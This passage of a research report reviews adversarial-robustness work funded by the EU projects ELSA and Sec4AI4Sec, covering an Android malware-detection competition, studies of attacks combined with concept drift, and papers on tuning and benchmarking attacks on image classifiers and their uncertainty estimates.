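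An attacker usually has to get an app past both networks, which is a real obstacle. The attacker also sees a score that comes sometimes from one network and sometimes from the other, which can confuse the competition's search because it used that score to tell whether a change had helped. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this confusion as an advantage, but it is a weaker kind of protection because it hinders the search without making changes that succeed rarer. An attack designed for both networks from the start might find many more successful changes.

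Their results for the first network alone suggest that part of the gain is real. It found 588 malicious apps when 25 features were changed, compared with the full system's 541, but only 155 when 100 were changed, compared with 249. It raised 85 false alarms, so it would not have qualified, but these figures suggest that adversarial training provided most of the protection against small attacks. The two-network design made more difference against large attacks, where it is hardest to tell whether a system is really protected or the attacker's search was just confused.

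The team also tuned DeepTrust on altered apps with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as in the test. The rules allowed this, but it means the result is little evidence of how DeepTrust would handle other kinds of attack. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of Android detectors, found that the benefits of adversarial training depend on the model, the features and the attack.

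The competition would have benefited from more entries and more attacks, but it does not seem to have had a second edition. The organisers do not appear to have published a paper on the results either, so the winners' paper is the fullest account.

### Studies that combine attacks with drift

The competition measured attacks and drift separately. The malicious apps in the attack tracks were newer than the training data, but the scores do not show whether attacks worked better on the newest apps. Three studies from 2026 examined attacks and drift together.

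In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida trained detectors on one year's Android apps and attacked them on apps from later years, using apps from 2008 to 2020. Accuracy under attack was lower on later apps than on apps from the training year, and the loss grew with the gap in years. For detectors that used permissions and similar features on real phones, the loss averaged 9.6 percentage points. Retraining on all earlier years cut this to 1.4 points but did not help detectors that used records of running apps. The attacks changed only feature vectors, so some of the altered vectors may not correspond to working apps.

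McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, came closest to answering the competition's question. They tested seven kinds of detector, including DREBIN's linear model and SecSVM, on apps from Google Play. They compared detectors that received monthly updates with labelled new apps, detectors that had adversarial training, and detectors that had both. These are averages over three years:

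| Training | F1 over time | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates that included altered apps | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Updates did almost nothing to protect detectors against attacks, and adversarial training did little to protect them against drift. A detector could resist both, but only if its developers kept training it for both, because ordinary updates gradually undid some of the effect of adversarial training.

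The lowest attack success rates in the table make the detectors look more robust than they are, because the attacks stayed the same for all three years. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attack full access to the hardened detectors, it succeeded about 10% of the time. In another test, they hardened detectors against half of the available kinds of change. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to those kinds and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. These results are a good reason for caution about DeepTrust, which has been tested only against the attacks in the competition.

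McFadden and colleagues' F1 scores are also far below the competition's. Without updates or hardening, DREBIN's model averaged 25.8% and SecSVM 24.7%. DREBIN led by an equally small margin in the competition. Its score there, 0.793, is probably higher partly because ELSA chose to test on clear-cut cases. ELSA counted an app as malicious only if ten antivirus programs flagged it, while McFadden and colleagues required two. When they raised their threshold to four, the share of 2022 malware that detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%.

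*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a Windows malware detector that adapts to drift. Without a defence, the detector failed against every attack on its feature vector and against 13% of attacks on the programs themselves. Training against one kind of attack reduced that kind's success rate to a few per cent but did not protect against the other.

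## Research on testing AI models in ELSA and Sec4AI4Sec

The Android competition used one fixed attack per track, so a better attack might have got more malware past the winning detector. Biggio and his co-authors have studied this weakness of attack-based tests, mostly on image classifiers, in papers that ELSA, Sec4AI4Sec or both helped to fund. This work belonged to WP1 in ELSA, and in Sec4AI4Sec it was part of a broader plan to secure software that contains AI.

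### Sec4AI4Sec's aims and objectives

Sec4AI4Sec's motto was "AI for better security, security for better AI", and each half describes one aim. "Security for better AI" meant protecting AI components against evasion, poisoning and similar attacks. According to the consortium's first periodic report, in CORDIS's *Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems*, the usual security tools do this poorly. They scan a program's code or probe the program while it runs, but a classifier may misread a stop sign even when its code has no errors. "AI for better security" meant using AI to help programmers find and repair flaws in ordinary software.

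The consortium had seven objectives:

1. methods for certifying AI components
2. trustworthy benchmark data for AI models and AI-driven security tools
3. attack algorithms and tests for the robustness and fairness of AI models
4. monitoring of running systems, to detect threats and correct bad configurations
5. fewer false alarms from tools that look for vulnerabilities
6. automatic creation and checking of security patches
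7. trials in realistic settings

The trials were to cover 5G core virtualisation (running the central functions of a mobile network as software), autonomous safety systems in aviation, and the assessment of third-party software. Airbus, SAP and Thales were among the partners, according to CORDIS. At the end of 2024, fifteen months into a three-year project, the consortium was still designing the trials.

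The objective closest to Biggio's research concerns attack algorithms and tests. By the end of 2024 the consortium had a searchable taxonomy of attacks on models and the systems around them, and an open-source benchmark for the security of machine-learning models. CORDIS's *Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems* lists the taxonomy among the deliverables as the result of Tasks 4.1 and 4.2, but the consortium doesn't credit it to a particular partner. Cagliari probably contributed, since PRALab's announced job was to test the robustness of AI models. It was not the only partner doing such tests, though, as the project's publications include a study of autonomous driving by researchers at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano.

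CORDIS lists 13 publications for Sec4AI4Sec. Three are about the security or testing of AI systems, and Biggio co-wrote one of them. Most of the others deal with flaws in ordinary software. The list leaves out at least one paper that acknowledges the grant, but it suggests that Biggio's speciality was a fairly small part of the project.

### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

Sec4AI4Sec faced opposite problems in testing ordinary code and testing AI models. Tools that scan ordinary code raise far too many alarms, so the consortium's remedy was to generate a test case that triggers the suspected flaw, proving it is real. An adversarial example likewise proves that a model has a flaw, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is secure, because a better attack might have succeeded. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares this to searching for bugs in software.

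In a hypothetical example, if a weak attack fools a model on 20 of 100 images and a stronger one fools it on 60, the measured robustness drops from 80% to 40%, although the model has not changed.

An attack can be weak simply because of its settings. Most attacks on image classifiers change the image in many small steps, following the gradient. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the changes that would work, and if they are too small, it runs out of steps before reaching one. The right step size varies by model, but testers often use the default settings.

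### Tuning an attack for each model

Mura, Floris, Biggio and six others tried to automate the choice of settings. They started from the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Biggio and three colleagues had published in 2021. Many attacks take a fixed limit ε and look for any change within it that fools the model. FMN looks for the smallest change that does so. At each step it works roughly like this:

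1. If the altered image currently fools the model, FMN tightens the limit on the size of the change, by about 5% in the early steps. If not, it loosens the limit by the same percentage.
2. It uses the gradient to adjust the change, so that the score of the correct class falls relative to the highest score of any other class.
3. It trims the change to fit the limit and the valid range of pixel values.

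FMN returns the smallest change that worked for each image, so one run gives the tester the model's robustness at every limit ε. If the smallest successful changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12, robustness is 75% at a limit of 4 and 50% at a limit of 8.

HO-FMN (hyperparameter optimisation for FMN) makes the parts of this attack interchangeable. Mura and colleagues combined three formulas for the attack's goal with several ways of taking and shrinking the steps, which gave 12 versions. They ran 32 trials of each version on the model under test. Eight trials used roughly random settings. For the other 24, a statistical model, updated after every trial, predicted which settings would lead to the smallest typical change.

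The researchers tested HO-FMN on 12 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks. Nine of the models classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and three classify the larger pictures of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of these models. Robust accuracy is the share of 1,000 test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. APGD is a widely used competing attack that adjusts its own step size.

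| Model | FMN, original settings | APGD, better of two versions | HO-FMN, top-ranked version | HO-FMN, best of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (M1) | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (M2) | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (M8) | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 (M9) | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |

Tuning lowered the measured robustness of all 12 models by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN. This is clear evidence that default settings make a model look more robust than it is, though the effect is much smaller than in the invented example.

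The comparison with APGD is closer. HO-FMN did better on ten of the 12 models, but on CIFAR-10 this compares the best of its three top-ranked versions with the better of two versions of APGD. Using only the version that tuning ranked first, HO-FMN won on four of the nine CIFAR-10 models, tied on one and lost on four. Some of the margins were tiny, such as one image in 1,000 for M1. Mura and colleagues also ran APGD without its usual random starts, to compare all the attacks on equal terms.

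Even a well-tuned attack can miss adversarial examples. RobustBench rates most models with an ensemble of four attacks. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that its figure for M1 is 70.7%. This is a percentage point below HO-FMN's best result. The gap may be chance, since the test images differ, but Mura and colleagues compared HO-FMN only with single attacks, so their results don't show that it could replace the ensemble.

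On one batch of 128 images, the method found the smallest changes in about 5 seconds, while APGD, which had to search for them by trying one limit after another, needed about 20. The 5 seconds don't include tuning, which took over four minutes per version and so would take most of an hour for all 12. The tester has to repeat the tuning for every new model, but a more accurate figure is worth the extra hour. A more serious limitation is that the study measures changes in only one way, by the largest change to any pixel value.

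The acknowledgements name Sec4AI4Sec but not ELSA, so HO-FMN counts as evidence only for the smaller project.

### Comparing attacks with AttackBench

HO-FMN improves one attack, whereas *AttackBench* compares existing attacks to find which ones a tester should use. In this paper, which acknowledges both ELSA and Sec4AI4Sec, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. They took the implementations from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code, and allowed each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image.

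To score an attack, they plot a model's robust accuracy against ε and compare the curve with that of an imaginary best attack. For each image, this best attack uses the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. Let A be the area under the tested attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, and B the area if no attack ever succeeded. Then

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

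If B is 1, A* is 0.4 and A is 0.55, the score is 0.45/0.6, or 75%. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%. The overall score is the average over several models.

Two implementations of the same attack, APGD, scored very differently on CIFAR-10 when the size of a change was measured as the sum of all pixel changes. The original code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26%. ART's version starts over five times by default instead of once, and the restarts used up the allowance before the attack had tried smaller changes. ART's version still fooled the models on 98.8% of images when the size of the change was unlimited, so a tester who checked only whether the attack worked would have missed the problem.

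The optimality score measures how close an attack's changes come to the smallest known ones, so a score of 26% doesn't mean that a model would appear robust on 74% of images. How much the attack distorts a robustness figure depends on the model and on ε. ART's version might do much better with a larger allowance.

Using the inventors' code doesn't guarantee a good result either. On ImageNet, with two other measures of size, the original APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1%, while another library's version scored 95.9% and 97%. The better version used a different default formula for the attack's goal, which rescales the model's output scores. Mura and colleagues found the same formula most reliable for HO-FMN, probably because raw output scores vary enormously between models and a single step size can't suit them all.

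The ranking has two limits. It compares attacks only with the others tested, so an attack can score near 100% without being close to the true minimum. The authors also ranked some of their own attacks. The top attack for changing as few pixels as possible, σ-zero, comes from a group that included Cinà, Pintor and Biggio, and the top attack for the Euclidean norm comes from a group that included Rony. Others can check the scores because they come from a fixed formula and the code is public, but an independent rerun would still be useful.

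No attack scored 100%, so the practical advice is to combine them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short follow-up without new experiments, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) connect the findings to the AI Act. They warn against using ready-made attacks without checking them, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. Article 15 of the Act names no approved attacks, so a provider could run a poor version of a respected attack in good faith and report a robustness figure that is far too high.

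### Attacks on a model's uncertainty

ELSA's agenda called for models to indicate when their predictions are uncertain, so that a person can take over. An attacker can also interfere with this, by making a model report high confidence on a doubtful image, so that nobody looks at it, or low confidence on everything, so that the people checking its answers can't keep up.

Ledda and colleagues, including Biggio, asked whether adversarial training also protects a model's uncertainty estimates. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

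H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. For each image, one attack pushes H as high as it can and another pushes it as low as it can. The gap between the two results is the "uncertainty span", and a smaller span means a more robust model.

Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Suppose that the true probability of "stop sign" for a blurred image is z. Ordinary training should lead the model to output z, but adversarial training leads it to

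α = z − β(2z − 1),

where β is the strength of the attack. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the model outputs 0.82. It is less confident than it should be, so an attacker has further to go to make it overconfident. Adversarial training also makes it harder to push an image towards the border between two classes, where uncertainty is highest. The authors acknowledge that the argument assumes an ideal balance between attack and defence, which real training may never reach.

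They then attacked 23 models from RobustBench, using 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Excluding one suspect result, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.335 to 0.920. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.348 to 2.272, but these figures exaggerate the difference between the datasets, because the highest possible entropy is three times as high with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as with CIFAR-10's ten.

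Most of the models were underconfident before the attacks, as the theory predicts. But the attacks made five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident. In the worst case, a model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point before the attack.

The suspect result, a span of only 0.149, would have been the best. That model's design hides useful gradients, so attacks that rely on gradients fail against it whether or not it is robust. HO-FMN and AttackBench address this problem. Ledda and colleagues marked the figure as unreliable and did not name a best model. They used one kind of attack throughout, so the other spans may also be too small.

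Ledda and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers can rely on existing robust models instead of building a special defence for uncertainty. One model classified a respectable 63.9% of images correctly under ordinary attacks, but had the largest span on CIFAR-10. They also tested the models on a mix of familiar images and images from classes the models had not been trained on. Before the attack, this model gave an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 84% of the time. After the attack, it did so 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. For five other models, the figure fell from 82–84% to 64–68%.

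The experiments also have no control group, since all 23 models had adversarial training. The comparison with undefended models comes from a 2023 study by the same researchers. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that adversarial training helps, but much weaker evidence that it is enough.

The study acknowledges ELSA but not Sec4AI4Sec. None of the three papers tests fairness, the other half of Sec4AI4Sec's objective on testing AI models.

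### The projects' own accounts

ELSA's consortium wrote in its first periodic report, on CORDIS, that WP1 had helped to make testing methods "more reliable and scalable". AttackBench supports the claim about reliability. But the report covers the period up to February 2024, and both AttackBench and the uncertainty study came out as preprints later that year, so the consortium must have been referring to earlier or unfinished work. There is less evidence for scalability. HO-FMN would be a good example because it computes its curves quickly, but the paper doesn't acknowledge ELSA.

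In that first report, the consortium counted more than 120 publications. Angelov's slides, from before the grant ended, list more than 200, with 80% at top-tier venues, along with more than 60 pieces of software and tools. These figures show that the network was productive and that much of its work satisfied demanding reviewers, but not how much of that work depended on ELSA's money. The uncertainty study acknowledges six projects and programmes, and AttackBench acknowledges five.

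Counting tools is even less informative. The count would include ART, even though Cinà and colleagues found that one of its attacks performed terribly at its default settings. A better measure would be how often people outside the network use a tool and whether it changes their results.

Neither project's periodic report nor Angelov's slides mention a company, standards body or regulator that tests its models with HO-FMN or AttackBench. Sec4AI4Sec's industrial partners would be the obvious first users. The consortium planned demonstrations with performance indicators set in advance, which could show whether its tools work outside the laboratory. On 5 December 2026, two months after the project's scheduled end, CORDIS's *#Sec4AI4Secs* still covered only the first fifteen months and had no results from any of the three trials. This may be due to the reporting schedule, since partners have sixty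 days after a project ends to submit their final report, and the Commission reviews it before publication.
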